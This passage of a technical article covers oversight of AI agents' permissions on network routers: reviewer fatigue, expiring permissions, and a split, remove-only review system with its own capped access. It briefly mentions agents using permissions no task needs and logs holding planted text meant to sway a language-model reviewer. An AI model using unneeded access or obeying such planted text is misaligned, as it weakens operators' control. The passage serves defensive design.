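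Operators should also count permission uses that match no task, because none of these figures captures the nightly configuration reads, in which the agent regularly uses a permission that no task needs. The target is zero, and operators should explain every exception.

### Reviewers who approve by habit

Suppose an operator has 50 agents with 40 permissions each. A quarterly review then involves 2,000 decisions, which take about 33 hours at one minute each. A busy engineer will probably approve most of them without reading them. The number of agents is also growing quickly. Microsoft (2026) reports that organizations have registered more than 50 million agents in its Agent 365 since May 2026.

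Shared templates reduce the reviewer's work. If the 50 agents use five templates, the reviewer has 200 decisions to make, plus any exceptions for individual agents. Software can also hide lines where neither the permission nor its circumstances have changed, and list powerful or unexplained permissions first. Fake permissions that no task needs can be added to test reviewers, just as test requests are used to test approvers.

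Changing whether permissions expire by default has a larger effect. Permissions that last until someone removes them leave excess access in place when a reviewer is careless. If they instead expire unless someone gives a reason to keep them, careless reviews cause false denials, which engineers notice and report. Expiry is therefore the better default for write permissions on live routers. Relying on expiry alone is too risky for permissions to undo changes or run emergency procedures, because the first sign of a mistake would be a failed recovery. Those permissions need a named owner who gets a reminder well before they expire.

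### The access of the review system

To compare permissions across 400 routers, a review system must read the access rules on all of them. Its database then shows which accounts can change which equipment, and an attacker could use it to choose a target. If the system can also edit those rules, whoever controls it can grant themselves any access, so the system could pose a greater risk than the agent whose excessive access it was meant to correct.

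Splitting the system reduces this danger. One program collects access rules with a read-only account that can't see the rest of the configuration. A person makes the decisions, and a second program carries them out. This second program can remove permissions but not add or widen them. A separate program issues new permissions.

A review program that can only remove access can still do harm by locking everyone out during a fault. It needs a limit on how many accounts it can change per hour, and it must not be able to change emergency accounts. AWS recommends capping each agent's permissions in a way that holds even if someone rewrites the agent's policy. The operator can cap the review programs' permissions in the same way. Someone outside the team that runs the review system should review the system's permissions.

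Language models can help a reviewer read long logs, but the logs may contain text planted to justify keeping a permission. Microsoft's December 2026 announcements describe a cautious arrangement for user accounts, in which an AI agent looks for gaps in sign-in protection and recommends policies with supporting evidence. An administrator must approve each change, and the new policies start in report-only mode. For network agents, the model could likewise suggest which permissions to narrow, while any suggestion to widen one would go to an engineer who reads the original log entries.
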